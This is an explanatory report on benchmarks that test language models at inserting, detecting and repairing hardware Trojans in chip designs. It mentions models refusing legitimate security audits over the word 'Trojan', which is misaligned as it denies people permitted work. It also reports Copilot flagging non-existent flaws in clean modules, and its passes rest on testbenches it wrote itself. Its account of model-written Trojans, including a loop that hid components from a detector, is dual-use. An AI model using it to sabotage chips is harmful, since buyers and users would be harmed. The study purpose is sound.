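# Measuring whether language models can sabotage or defend hardware designs

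## Chip designs, hardware Trojans and what the tests ask of a model

Engineers describe a digital chip in code before it is manufactured, and large language models can now read and write that code. A model could therefore help one person hide a malicious circuit in a design and help another find and remove it. Researchers have begun to measure both abilities. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025) counted 21 publications in 2023 that applied language models and related networks to hardware design and security, and about 250 in 2025.

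A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, malicious change to a chip design that either stays hidden until some condition arises or acts unseen all the time. For example, a few extra gates in an encryption core could send the secret key out through a debug port. To judge a test of Trojan-writing or Trojan-finding, it helps to know how a chip is designed and made, because the stage at which an attacker changes the design determines what a defender can compare it with.

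### From code to silicon

An encryption core, for example, is a small block of a chip that takes 128 bits of data and a secret key and returns the data scrambled. It starts as a specification in ordinary language. The design house, the firm responsible for the chip, decides which blocks to write itself and which to buy ready-made from outside vendors. These purchased blocks are called IP (intellectual property). In this example, the design house buys the encryption core.

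The vendor writes the core at register-transfer level (RTL), usually in a language called Verilog. RTL code describes what a circuit does from one tick of the clock to the next. For example, one line might make a register store the output of the current encryption round at each tick. The code does not yet specify how many gates this needs or where they will sit.

Engineers then simulate the code with a testbench, which is more code that feeds inputs to the design and checks its outputs. For the encryption core, a testbench might supply a thousand blocks of data with known keys and compare each result with the published answer.

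After simulation comes synthesis, in which a program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of connected logic gates. The core's netlist might record that the output of gate 4,017 feeds gates 4,020 and 5,112, with thousands of similar entries. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) describes a separate check at this point, in which engineers compare the netlist with the RTL to catch any change that synthesis introduced. Engineers also add test structures that give them access to the inside of the finished chip, place the gates on the chip's surface and route the wires between them. The design house sends the resulting layout file to a foundry, the factory that patterns it onto silicon wafers. Packaging and a last round of tests follow.

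Few firms do all of this themselves. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), most design houses no longer run an up-to-date factory and have to trust the foundry to build exactly the layout they sent. Before the layout reaches the foundry, the core passes from its vendor to an integrator, who combines it with other blocks on a larger chip, and goes through design tools that other companies wrote. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) sorts attacks by which of three parties are dishonest: the block vendor, the developer of the whole chip, or the foundry. There are seven combinations with at least one dishonest party. GHOST, presented in *Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024), and *CITADEL* (2026) are frameworks that use language models to insert Trojans. Both assume a dishonest integrator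 between an honest designer and an honest foundry. This assumption suits a language model because the integrator has the RTL as text.

The defender's task is also easier if the integrator is the attacker, because the vendor still holds a golden reference, a copy of the design known to be clean. Comparing the integrator's version of the encryption core with the vendor's original would reveal every change, innocent or not. If the vendor planted the Trojan, the buyer has only the infected copy. Checking the netlist against the RTL doesn't help in that case, because synthesis carries the Trojan into the netlist and the two match. Shakya and colleagues note that most purchased blocks arrive encrypted or as finished layouts, so there may be no RTL for a language model to read.

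### Trojans and ordinary mistakes

Most Trojans have a trigger and a payload, though an always-on Trojan needs no trigger. The trigger activates the Trojan; in the encryption core, it could be a circuit that detects one particular input block. The payload does the harm, for instance by outputting the key instead of the encrypted data. Triggers and payloads both come in many classes.

A rare trigger survives testing because a testbench can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A 128-bit input has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A testbench that tried a billion random blocks would hit the one that activates the Trojan with a probability of roughly 3 × 10^-30, and trying every value at a billion per second would take some 10^22 years. Shakya and colleagues even treat getting past all the common manufacturing tests as a basic characteristic of a Trojan. One should therefore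 expect an infected core to pass the testbench, just as a sound one would.

A chip can also leak secrets by accident. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security weakness run by MITRE, has a section for hardware. One entry, CWE-226, covers designs that fail to erase sensitive data before the memory that held it is reused. It appears on MITRE's list of the *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025). In *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios*, Mell and Bojanova (2024) counted 108 hardware entries in 13 categories as of April 2024. They use "weakness" for a type of fault and "vulnerability" for an instance of it in a particular chip or program.

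MITRE's *CWE-1431* describes a weakness that fits the encryption core. Its example core runs ten rounds and keeps the intermediate result in a register wired straight to the output, so anyone who watches the output can read the intermediate results and may be able to work back to the secrets. A separate signal rises when the final result is ready. A testbench that reads the output only at that moment will miss the leak, because every answer it checks will be correct. A small change fixes this by keeping the output at zero until the final result is ready. UC San Diego's *Putting a Name to a Face* recounts how a team found this weakness in a memory controller of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, by tracking where sensitive information could flow through the design, and then proposed the catalogue entry.

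If a dishonest integrator had made the same connection on purpose, the code would be identical, but it would count as a Trojan. As Shakya and colleagues write, "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot." A benchmark's builder can label a circuit a Trojan only because they know who put it there and why. *CITADEL* makes the distinction even less clear, since it uses CWE entries to guide where its Trojans go.

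The distinction between accidental weaknesses and Trojans still matters for testing, because a Trojan's author can choose a trigger that the usual tests will miss, while nobody has tried to hide an accidental weakness. How well a model finds one is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds the other.

Language models also introduce security weaknesses by accident when they write hardware code. In *HardSecBench* (2026), Verilog written by models passed the security checks 44.93% of the time. A firm that uses a model to write its RTL may be creating weaknesses that it later asks a model to find.

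Either sort of flaw is hard to fix once the chip exists because, unlike a software bug, it is part of the physical circuit. Santana, Gyaase and Zheng (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs*, describe such flaws as difficult or impossible to patch after fabrication. Firmware can sometimes work around the faulty part, but correcting it requires a new layout, another manufacturing run and new chips for everyone who has the old ones. Field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the owner can reload, are a partial exception. It is therefore more practical to look for flaws in the RTL, while the design is still text and can be fixed by editing it.

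### The four tasks

In an insertion task, the model receives clean RTL and a description of the harm the tester wants, and returns an altered design. The altered core has to encrypt correctly in normal use and misbehave when the trigger fires, so a checker needs to test both behaviors. Some studies give this task to a model alone, while others give it to people working with a model, as in a competition that Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026) describe in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*.

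In a detection task, the model judges whether a design contains a Trojan or a weakness. *AttackonCTF* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on designs with 50 planted vulnerabilities from 27 CWE categories. Its detection rate is the share of those 50 that the detector identifies correctly. The study also measured accuracy, because a detector that reported every possible weakness in every design would get a perfect detection rate but be useless.

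In localisation, the model must also identify the lines or signals that contain the flaw. An engineer with a ten-thousand-line design gets little from being told only that a flaw exists. Knechtel and colleagues report that VeriCWEty, a system for finding weaknesses in Verilog, identified the line containing the bug with 96% accuracy. However, the language model in that system only turns each line of code into a list of numbers, from which a small conventional classifier makes the decision. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would perform if given the same file.

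In a repair task, the model must remove a weakness without changing anything else. Santana and colleagues tried this with Microsoft Copilot on 32 small Verilog modules, 27 with a known weakness and five without. Copilot often fixed the flaw but sometimes changed what the circuit did, for example by adding privilege checks to modules that didn't need them. The researchers attribute these changes to missing context. Copilot received each module without a statement of its intended behaviour, so it had to guess, as a human engineer would have.

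### Who would use the scores

Tests of detection, localisation and repair are the most useful to a chip firm, which must decide whether a model may join the review of purchased blocks, how many engineers should check its reports, and whether to accept its patches. For these decisions, a separate score for each type of weakness is more useful than a single total. MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Suggested Use Cases* (2025) proposes that design teams build their review checklists from its list of weaknesses. Scores broken down by CWE would show a team which items on such a checklist it could reasonably give to a model.

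The insertion score matters more to an AI developer, who can use it to help decide whether to release a model, which requests the model should refuse and what kinds of use to monitor. A regulator might also consider this score when deciding whether developers must test for this ability before release. Detection scores could matter to a regulator too, if a chip maker offered a model's review as evidence that a chip is safe for sensitive uses.

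These readers need different measurements even on the same task. The chip firm needs to know how well the model performs with the firm's own tools and staff. A developer worried about misuse needs to know how much a determined attacker could get out of the model with the best tools they could build, and a low score from one plain prompt is poor evidence about that. A regulator comparing two developers needs both to have run the same test.

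### What a score belongs to

These tests are meant to measure the model, but every result also depends on the harness (the software around the model, including prompts, tools, feedback loops and limits on time or attempts), the set of designs and the checker. Changing any of these can change the score a lot.

The harness can change a model's score even when the prompt stays the same. Knechtel and colleagues cite a study that varied only the settings with which open-source models generate text, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The study tried 108 combinations of settings on tests of writing chip code. A single model's scores differed by up to 25.5 percentage points between its best and worst settings, and a well-tuned model with 120 billion parameters beat a badly configured one with 397 billion. Refusals can also distort a score, because a scoring program that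 counts them as wrong answers records them as a lack of skill. The same review describes models that turned down legitimate security audits because the request contained a word such as "Trojan".

The choice of designs matters at least as much. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) point out in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that industrial chips often contain hundreds of thousands to millions of nets (the connections between gates), far more than public benchmarks do. They planted Trojan-like patterns in industrial-size designs, and the machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find them. Those detectors were not language models, but a good score on 32 single modules or one encryption core still should not reassure anyone about a whole chip.

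Santana and colleagues report that 27 of their 32 modules (84%) passed, meaning that each got through a testbench Copilot itself had written. They name these testbenches as Copilot's greatest weakness. Copilot claimed to find at least one vulnerability in each of the five clean modules, so it would have scored zero out of five if the measure had been whether it left clean designs alone. Three of the five still counted as passes because their testbenches ran without a failure.

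Holding the harness, the designs and the checker fixed while swapping only the model removes the crudest errors, but it doesn't make the measurement neutral. In the study of settings that Knechtel and colleagues cite, the rankings of configurations on two Verilog benchmarks were almost uncorrelated. Any fixed settings will suit some models and tasks better than others, so the gap between two models' scores will partly reflect the tester's choice of settings.

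## Choosing the threat, the starting designs and the reference answers

A benchmark's builder has to make several choices before testing any model. The first is to define the threat, including who the attacker is, which files they may change, and what the defender can compare the result with.

### The attacker and the clean copy

For GHOST, Faruque and colleagues assume that the dishonest integrator has no time to study the vendor's block, and so has a language model read it, choose where to insert the Trojan and write it. The integrator can change only the RTL. The foundry and the chip's users never see the vendor's original, so they must judge the altered design without it.

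Detection is hard here mostly because the model doesn't have the original design. If the builder supplies it, the model only has to read a list of changed lines. One example is AES-T800, an infected encryption core in Trust-Hub, the public collection of Trojans that most researchers in this field use. In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) compared the entry's clean and infected folders and found six files in the clean one and ten in the infected one, including a new file with "Trojan" in its name. A detector could therefore get this entry right without analyzing the circuit.

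The task can still be hard when the defender has a clean copy of the design. If the integrator also made dozens of honest edits, the defender has to work out which change is malicious, as an engineer does when a contractor returns a block. This is reasonable to test, but the scores should be reported separately from scores on designs the defender judged without a clean copy.

GHOST's assumption also rules out fewer detection methods than Faruque and colleagues claim. They list keyword searches and comparisons of port lists (a block's named inputs and outputs) among the methods that need a golden reference, but neither needs one. A keyword search needs only the suspect file. In their test, a search for words like "backdoor" and "leak" flagged 12 of their 14 working Trojans, and it stopped working only after they renamed the signals. A defender can check the ports against the vendor's data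 sheet, which could expose the four Trojans that wait for a signal on an input pin the original block doesn't have.

A defender without the clean RTL may still have a data sheet, a testbench with the expected outputs, or a vendor who can answer questions, so it isn't enough for a builder to write "no golden reference".

The files also have to fit the threat. Shakya and colleagues give the example of EthernetMAC10GE-T200, a network controller in Trust-Hub that comes as an infected layout with a clean netlist and no RTL. Without RTL, it can't represent a vendor who sells infected RTL. It could represent a dishonest foundry, but someone would first have to generate a clean layout from the netlist, because a design house always has its own copy of the layout it sent out.

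### RTL, netlists and analogue circuits

The threat largely determines whether to use RTL or a netlist. A dishonest vendor or integrator can edit RTL, which suits a language model because the code has meaningful names and is fairly short. Synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, which loses many of those names and is much longer. The AES encryption core in the GHOST experiments has 768 lines of RTL but 169,168 cells (the ready-made gates that make up a netlist), so a model that can handle the RTL may fail on the netlist of the same circuit.

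Analogue circuits are a bigger change, because they work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. Engineers describe them as lists of transistors, resistors and capacitors and the nodes that connect them. In *LATENT*, Chaudhuri, Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty (2025) had GPT-4o-mini add malicious components to such lists. In each round, the model chose a component and the nodes to attach it to, a simulator ran the altered circuit, and SPICED, a detector built on a language model, marked suspicious lines. If SPICED flagged the new component, the model undid the change and tried something else. The loop stopped after three consecutive rounds without a flag, or when the circuit reached a limit on added components.

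Over 15 circuits, SPICED missed an average of 94.4% of the added components, compared with 23.7% when the model had a single try without feedback. (The formula printed in the paper gives the share that SPICED flagged, but the text and results treat the number as the share it missed.) The loop kept whatever this one detector missed, so the result shows that the model could adapt to SPICED but is weak evidence about any other detector. SPICED's code wasn't public, so Chaudhuri and colleagues rebuilt it and ran it on GPT-4o-mini, the same model that wrote the Trojans.

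The analogue case also shows why a standard for stealth at one level can't simply carry over to another. LATENT's Trojans were active over 15.7% of the input range on average. A digital Trojan active that often wouldn't be stealthy, because a testbench with random inputs would trigger it within a few tries. Chaudhuri and colleagues count LATENT's Trojans as stealthy because two earlier analogue Trojans, A2 and DELTA, were active over 34.3% and 43.2% of the range in the same circuits.

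Twelve of the 15 circuits are tiny, with 20 to 25 nodes each. The team picked them from a public set, and the model added three to six components to each. The largest circuit, a voltage regulator, has 1,655 nodes. In the paper, the attacker is a dishonest foundry, but the experiment ends with a simulated component list, so it doesn't show that the extra parts would fit into a finished layout.

### What a small design leaves out

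GHOST's other two designs are a memory (SRAM) controller of 52 lines and a serial port (UART) of 430. Faruque and colleagues rank the SRAM controller as easy, the UART as medium and the AES core as hard, the same order as their line counts. The order changes after synthesis, when the UART has only 329 cells and the SRAM controller has 10,964. Line count is a sensible guide to difficulty for a model that reads RTL, but for a detector that works on netlists, the UART is by far the smallest of the three.

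The size of the original design also affects how well a Trojan hides. GPT-4 put a counter-based trigger into both the UART and the AES core. The UART Trojan added 75 cells, or 22.8% of the design. The AES Trojan added 375 cells, but that was only 0.22% of the design. Someone looking for unexplained growth would be much more likely to notice the UART Trojan.

Single blocks like these also don't test whether a defender can search a whole chip, because the defender already knows which block to inspect. A system-on-chip combines processors, memories and other blocks, so the trigger could sit in one block and the payload in another, and neither file would look wrong by itself. Krieg thinks a realistic attack would probably combine malicious hardware with malicious software, but a test on one module has no software to inspect.

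The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the design. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean modules. On three clean modules, it would probably raise no false alarms, and the tester might report a perfect record. On a chip with 200 clean modules and one infected module, it would raise about ten false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

Faruque and colleagues say that moving to larger designs is difficult because models can take in only a limited length of text. Their GPT-4 could handle 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at once, but the Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same experiments could handle about two million, so length was already not the main obstacle for some models. They also describe work by Kokolakis and colleagues, who first narrowed down the code of CVA6, an open-source processor, in stages. A person had to write the prompts for each insertion. Anyone who adopts this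 approach should say who narrowed down the code, because choosing the right file is a large part of the task.

A large design can also be repetitive. Trust-Hub's b19 circuit, the test case in *Reusing Verification Assertions as Security Checkers for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022), contains four copies of one processor, each with the same Trojan. Shakya and colleagues concede that most Trust-Hub entries are small and that some detection methods might become infeasible on industrial designs. They left larger entries and systems-on-chip to future work.

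### How Trust-Hub came about, and how big it is

Shakya and colleagues built Trust-Hub because each research team was testing its detector on its own Trojans, which left no way to compare detectors. They ran analysis tools over clean circuits to find connections, or nets, that rarely change value, lie off the slowest paths or escape standard factory tests. In an Ethernet controller with 102,669 nets, this left 494 places where a Trojan's inputs would be hard to notice. They then inserted the Trojans by hand. The documentation gives the exact location and effect of each Trojan. Most entries have one testbench for the clean design and another that triggers the Trojan, but only some include a golden reference.

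Published counts of the collection differ. Shakya and colleagues gave 91 entries in 2017, although the total in their table is 88. *ATTRITION* (2022), which presents a tool for generating Trojans, also gives 91. *Trojan Playground* (2023) gives 96, and Krieg gives 106. The collection has probably grown, but *ATTRITION* dates its last update to 2017, so people may also have grouped its entries differently.

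A figure of 86 also circulates, and it seems to be a mistake. In the journal version of the GHOST paper, Faruque and colleagues write that only 3 of 86 Trust-Hub benchmarks are effective, and they cite Krieg. Krieg's own figure is 3 of 83, which is also how *Trojan Playground* reports it. The 83 are the entries he examined out of 106. He left out eight layout-level entries that had no clean version to compare with, several netlists whose Trojans resembled ones he was already studying, and some entries that a script had generated. (The group sizes in his overview would leave 82, but a difference of one hardly matters.)

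### What the audit tested

Krieg calls an entry effective only if it has all four of these properties:

- Correctness: the clean and infected designs both do what their specifications say, and the code follows good design practice.
- Maliciousness: the Trojan harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its data, and the attacker can actually set it off.
- Stealthiness: the Trojan stays hidden during design and checking, adds no files or ports that a user would notice, and is very unlikely to fire by accident.
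- Persistence: the Trojan survives synthesis and routine optimisation.

Krieg applied these criteria to AES-T800, for example. Its documentation describes a Trojan that leaks the secret key after a certain sequence of inputs, so it is malicious. The trigger worked as described when he simulated the RTL. When he synthesised the design and simulated it again, the trigger switched on as soon as the circuit came out of reset, without the input sequence, because synthesis turns the code as written into the wrong kind of storage element. The Trojan also needs the buyer to connect an extra output. Otherwise, optimisation may delete the whole malicious circuit. Krieg therefore failed the entry on correctness, stealthiness and persistence.

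The three entries that passed are BasicRSA-T100, memctrl-T100 and wb_conmax-T300. All 28 AES entries failed.

The other 80 of the 83 entries failed for very different reasons. In Krieg's results, at least 30 failed only on correctness. Nine of those are RTL versions of a serial port whose clean design can't send data. Their Trojans work, stay hidden and survive synthesis, so they could still test whether a model can find malicious code if the builder repairs the host design. Most of the others are netlists, and their fault is more serious, because a Trojan that can never fire is no threat. Krieg used a solver to look for inputs that would fire the triggers and found none in almost all cases. Shakya and colleagues describe a step that confirms each generated trigger can fire, so either the step was skipped for these entries or something was lost when the designs moved from their tools to Krieg's.

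Some of the verdicts depend on Krieg's threat model, in which the attacker supplies a block that must fit in place of the original without extra wiring. An added port disqualifies a design under that model because the buyer would notice it. In GHOST's threat model, the integrator is the attacker and could connect the port themselves. Some of the style judgements are also debatable, such as counting mixed tabs and spaces against AES-T800.

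*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) supports Krieg's general picture. It described the Trust-Hub Trojans it analysed as a small subset of simple ones, and it left out RS232-T200 because that entry has no payload. Krieg failed the same entry on maliciousness seven years later. By contrast, *Reusing Verification Assertions as Security Checkers for Hardware Trojan Detection* treats Trust-Hub's Trojans as representative of real ones because they are small and rarely activate. Nobody can check that, since Krieg knew of no reported real-world attack to compare the Trojans with.

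Trust-Hub is also less varied than its size suggests. Of the 83 entries in the audit, 53 are versions of two designs, the AES core and the RS232 serial port. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) tested two conventional machine-learning detectors on 16 netlists, and both did worse on designs from a family absent from their training data. The tester may not control a language model's training data, but the same problem arises if the examples in the model's prompt come from the family it is tested on.

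### Trojans by hand, by script and by model

Hand-made Trojans take expert time and reflect their makers' habits. Scripts such as TRIT add Trojans to netlists faster, and some of TRIT's output is in Trust-Hub. Krieg excluded those entries from his audit because their triggers are random and their payloads alter random signals, so he couldn't say what an attacker would want from them. *ATTRITION* similarly criticizes Trust-Hub itself for placing Trojans on randomly chosen rare nets, whereas a real attacker would place them to evade detection.

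Other tools learn where to put a Trojan. MIMIC, as *Trojan Playground* describes it, extracts 16 features from existing Trojans, generates many candidates and ranks them against a reference. Any fault in the existing Trojans can carry over to the new ones. *ATTRITION* uses reinforcement learning to produce Trojans meant to evade particular detectors. This is closer to what an attacker would do, but it complicates comparisons, because a detector used in the tool's training will look worse than one that wasn't.

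Language models can write a complete Trojan from a short description. In *NETLAM*, Sarkar, Arya and Chowdhury (2026) argue for this use on the grounds that Trust-Hub has 106 Trojans, while the possibilities are virtually infinite. Their tools turn netlists into graphs, find vulnerable points and write new Trojans. They started from Trust-Hub's 28 AES entries, none of which passed Krieg's audit, and report five Trojans that the collection lacks.

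More variety would help, but the evidence for these five Trojans is weak. Sarkar and colleagues cite high CVSS scores as a sign of stealth, but CVSS measures how severe a vulnerability is, not how well hidden it is. They also report that all five passed a formal equivalence check against the clean circuit. A complete check proves that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input, so a Trojan that changed one of those outputs should fail it. The five might leak information through something the check ignores, such as power consumption or an added output. The check might have covered only a limited number of clock cycles, or the Trojans might not work. Anyone who wants to use them as reference answers needs to find out which explanation is right.

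A model's description of its own Trojan isn't a reliable answer key either. When Faruque and colleagues gave Llama 3 a minimal prompt for a Trojan that shuts a memory down, five of the ten results corrupted data instead. The comments in one of those five still described the Trojan as denial of service. If the builder had copied the label from the comments, a detector that described the circuit correctly would have been marked wrong.

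### Injected bugs and natural ones

The builder has to use injected Trojans because there are no known real ones. For accidental weaknesses, the builder can either plant them, as *AttackonCTF* did with its 50 vulnerabilities, or collect mistakes that engineers made, such as the leak in OpenTitan's memory controller. Faruque and colleagues mention earlier work that used each approach. One team trained language models on a dataset of hardware defects and their fixes, and another had ChatGPT insert vulnerabilities into designs.

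The builder of a benchmark knows where an injected bug is and can repeat it in ten designs. But builders tend to choose faults that are easy to describe, and the edit may look out of place in the surrounding code. A natural bug comes with the complexity of a real project and shows what engineers actually get wrong. However, the fix is often public, so a model may have seen it in training. Natural bugs are also limited to those somebody found, which probably favours bugs that existing tools and reviewers can catch.

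None of the sources here compares a model's scores on injected and natural hardware bugs in the same designs, so they don't show whether one score predicts the other. A suite could include both kinds of bug and report the scores separately.

Either way, the list of answers may be incomplete. A real design can contain bugs that nobody has reported, and a detector that finds one will lose points for a false alarm. For example, an automatic scorer would mark a model wrong for correctly calling the "clean" version of Trust-Hub's serial port broken.

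### What a suite should document

- The attacker, the files they may change, and the parties that the suite assumes to be honest.
- Everything the defender receives, including data sheets and testbenches, with separate scores for tests with and without a clean copy.
- The level of each design, its lines of code and its cell count after synthesis, with the names and versions of the tools.
- The source and version of each starting design, and evidence that the clean version works.
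- Who or what made each Trojan or bug. If a tool tuned it against a detector, the suite should name the detector.
- The intended trigger and harm of each Trojan, its exact location, and a testbench that fires it both before and after synthesis.
- A verdict on each of Krieg's four properties under the suite's own threat, with the reason for keeping any entry that fails one.
- For each natural bug, the faulty version, the fix and the date when the fix became public.
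- A rule for reports of faults that aren't in the answer key, such as having an engineer review them before they count as false alarms.
- The family each entry belongs to, and which entries served for training, as examples in prompts or for testing. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* also asks for scores by family, and for results with whole families held out next to the pooled ones.
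- A version number and a public list of known faults.

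## Classifying attacks by trigger and payload

A benchmark score covers only the kinds of attack in the benchmark, so its builder needs to name those kinds and set rules for applying the names. Karri, Rajendran and colleagues (2010) proposed an early taxonomy of hardware Trojans in *Trustworthy Hardware*, and Shakya and colleagues extended earlier taxonomies to build Trust-Hub. Their taxonomy describes each Trojan by six attributes: the stage at which the attacker inserts it, the level of description it changes (such as RTL or layout), how it activates, its effect, its location on the chip, and physical characteristics such as its size.

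When a language model edits RTL, the threat fixes the insertion stage and the abstraction level. The starting design limits where a Trojan can go, and most of its physical characteristics don't exist until someone lays out the chip. Trojans therefore differ mainly in how they are activated (the trigger) and what they do (the payload).

### Triggers

An always-on Trojan starts working when the chip powers up. Every test run exercises it, so it stays hidden only if the tests don't measure its effect, such as a slight change in power consumption that leaks a key. Shakya and colleagues count 11 always-on Trojans in Trust-Hub and 79 with a trigger.

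A combination trigger fires when certain signals hold certain values at the same time. *CITADEL* gives a simple example in which a rare combination of signals makes the Trojan override the circuit's output.

Other triggers fire after events happen in a certain order or a set number of times, so they need storage elements to track what has already happened. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) uses the standard names, "sequential" for triggers with this memory and "combinational" for those without it.

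Triggers that wait for a sequence of events and triggers that count events differ in how likely they are to fire in ordinary use. *TroPUF* (2026) compares them in hand-made Trojans for physical unclonable functions, circuits that identify a chip by its tiny manufacturing differences. One of its triggers waits for an ordered series of events that ordinary use is unlikely to produce. Another counts how often the circuit starts, so it will eventually fire in any chip that stays in use. A suite should record which kind of trigger each Trojan has, even if it puts both kinds in the same class.

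In Trust-Hub's taxonomy, external triggers depend on a user's input or a signal from another component, while internal triggers depend on elapsed time or a physical condition such as temperature.

These classes overlap, and researchers define them differently. Shakya and colleagues use RS232-T1700, a Trojan in a serial port, as their example of an external trigger, but its trigger is also a combination of signals. Faruque and colleagues reserve "external" for a dedicated input pin. They class one of GHOST's Trojans as internal, although whoever is at the other end of the serial line can trigger it by sending a particular byte.

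The confusion comes from mixing where the trigger signal comes from with whether the trigger needs memory. In their preprint, Faruque and colleagues labelled triggers only as internal or external. The journal version also labels each trigger as combinational or sequential, which makes their collection much easier to compare with others. A single list of classes needs a rule for triggers that fit more than one class, for example that "external" applies only to triggers on a dedicated pin.

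### Payloads

A Trojan that changes a circuit's function makes it produce wrong results or skip a check. One that leaks information sends out a secret, often while the circuit otherwise works normally. A denial-of-service Trojan stops the circuit from working. One that degrades performance leaves the results correct but makes the chip run slower, use more power or wear out sooner.

Degraded performance is the hardest of these to carry over to RTL. In Trust-Hub, EthernetMAC10GE-T100 widens one wire so that neighbouring signals interfere with each other, and EthernetMAC10GE-T400 narrows some of the power lines. RTL doesn't describe the physical width of wires, so a model that edits RTL has to degrade performance another way, such as by adding idle cycles. Only three Trust-Hub entries have this payload, and a detector's score on them would be little evidence of how well it detects the RTL kind.

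*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) presents a taxonomy that divides triggers and payloads into digital and analogue types. The distinction matters especially for leaks, because a digital simulation shows a key leaving through a pin but not one readable from the chip's power consumption.

The line between denial of service and changed function is also unclear. Shakya and colleagues list denial of service as an example of changed functionality early in their paper, then treat it as a separate class. Some of their entries have several effects, so the counts for the four effects add up to 96, while the table totals 88 entries.

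GHOST has similar borderline cases. One Trojan in the AES core clears the encryption state for one cycle whenever a counter reaches a million, and Faruque and colleagues label it denial of service. Another makes the serial port drop one packet each time a counter fills up, and they label it changed function. Someone else could reasonably swap the two labels. A rule about duration would help, but it could change the totals a lot. If denial of service had to last until a reset, only two of the six GHOST Trojans with that label would keep it.

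### What GHOST and TrojanLoC can compare

GHOST fixes the payload and leaves most of the choice of trigger to the model. Faruque and colleagues asked each of three models for three payloads (changed function, leaked information and denial of service) in each of three designs, and 14 of the 27 requests led to a working Trojan. Because every model received the same requests, the results allow a rough comparison of models and payloads, although each combination of model, design and payload had only one attempt.

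These Trojans don't allow a fair comparison of triggers. The sample prompts suggest a rare series of inputs as the trigger for Trojans that change the circuit's function or deny service, and an ordinary-looking signal or state for those that leak information. The models followed these hints only some of the time. Of the four working Trojans that change the circuit's function, two count clock cycles, one uses a dedicated pin and one waits for a single byte, so none waits for a series of inputs. All six denial-of-service Trojans wait for a repeated condition or a count. If a detector did badly on those six, it would be unclear whether the payload or the trigger was responsible.

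Triggers also differ by model. All three of GHOST's cycle counters came from GPT-4, while three of Gemini's five working Trojans are triggered by a very unlikely run of repeated values. A detector that scored better on GPT-4's Trojans might just be better at finding counters.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called TrojanInS to train and test *TrojanLoC*, their system for finding Trojans in RTL. They started with about 4,000 clean designs from VeriGen, a collection of Verilog from public code and teaching materials, and kept only designs with a single top-level module. GPT-4.1 then wrote four infected versions of each design, one for each payload class, including degraded performance.

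This gave more than 17,000 infected designs. The full dataset has 22,065 modules, about a fifth of them clean, and roughly 2.46 million lines of code. The average module is therefore about 112 lines long, compared with 768 for GHOST's AES core.

TrojanInS is much better than GHOST for comparing payloads. It has thousands of examples of each payload, in equal numbers and in the same starting designs, so a difference in detection is unlikely to come from the choice of designs. But one model wrote every Trojan, so the dataset can't show whether another model's Trojans would be harder to find. Xiao and colleagues also don't classify the Trojans by trigger, so a detector could miss every counter-triggered Trojan without the scores by family revealing it.

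The two schemes can't be merged directly either. Someone building a common table could match three of the four TrojanInS families to GHOST's payloads by name, but would still have to work out the trigger of each of those 17,000 Trojans.

### Empty cells

A coverage table, with triggers down the side and payloads across the top, makes such gaps visible. Here are GHOST's 14 working Trojans, based on the descriptions that Faruque and colleagues give, with "external" meaning a dedicated pin:

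| Trigger | Changed function | Leaked information | Denial of service | Degraded performance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combination of signals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequence or count | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| External | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only six of the 16 cells contain any Trojans. A detector that found every Trojan except the two with combination triggers would score 12 out of 14, or 86%, even though it missed that entire class and was never tested on the other ten cells. Averaging the three trigger classes with equal weight would lower its score to 67%, which is more informative but still leaves out the always-on row.

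Some empty cells can't sensibly be filled. For example, the first test anyone ran would expose an always-on Trojan that stops the circuit completely. A builder should mark such a cell "not applicable" and use zero only for attacks that are possible but missing from the suite.

Shakya and colleagues publish Trust-Hub's totals separately for each heading. These totals show some gaps, such as having no Trojans located in a memory, which GHOST's five Trojans in an SRAM controller would help to fill. But separate totals for triggers and payloads don't show how the two are combined. For example, a collection could have many Trojans with external triggers and many that leak information, but none with both features.

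The table should also show how many times the tester requested each combination. GHOST has zeros under "Degraded performance" because nobody asked for that payload. The entry for leaks triggered by a sequence or count is zero even though the models had nine chances to write one, because none of the four leaks that worked had that kind of trigger.

### Where the label comes from

Researchers can label a Trojan by the tester's request, the model's description of its code, or the circuit's behavior in simulation. Xiao and colleagues label each Trojan in TrojanInS with the family they requested. They call the designs validated but describe no simulation of the Trojans. They label individual lines by comparing the infected file with the clean one, so a harmless line that GPT-4.1 changed can count as part of the Trojan.

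GHOST has labels of all three kinds. Each Trojan's identifier indicates the requested payload, the model classifies its own Trojan in terms similar to Trust-Hub's, and Faruque and colleagues write testbenches by hand to check that the Trojan behaves as intended.

These sources can disagree about a single file. Llama 3's data-corrupting Trojan, for example, was wrongly labeled "denial of service" in both the request and the comments. Faruque and colleagues report that the file also contained a syntax error. A strict Verilog compiler would reject it, so a simulation would show no working Trojan.

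Simulation should decide, because a detector has to deal with what the circuit actually does, whatever the tester wanted or the model claimed.

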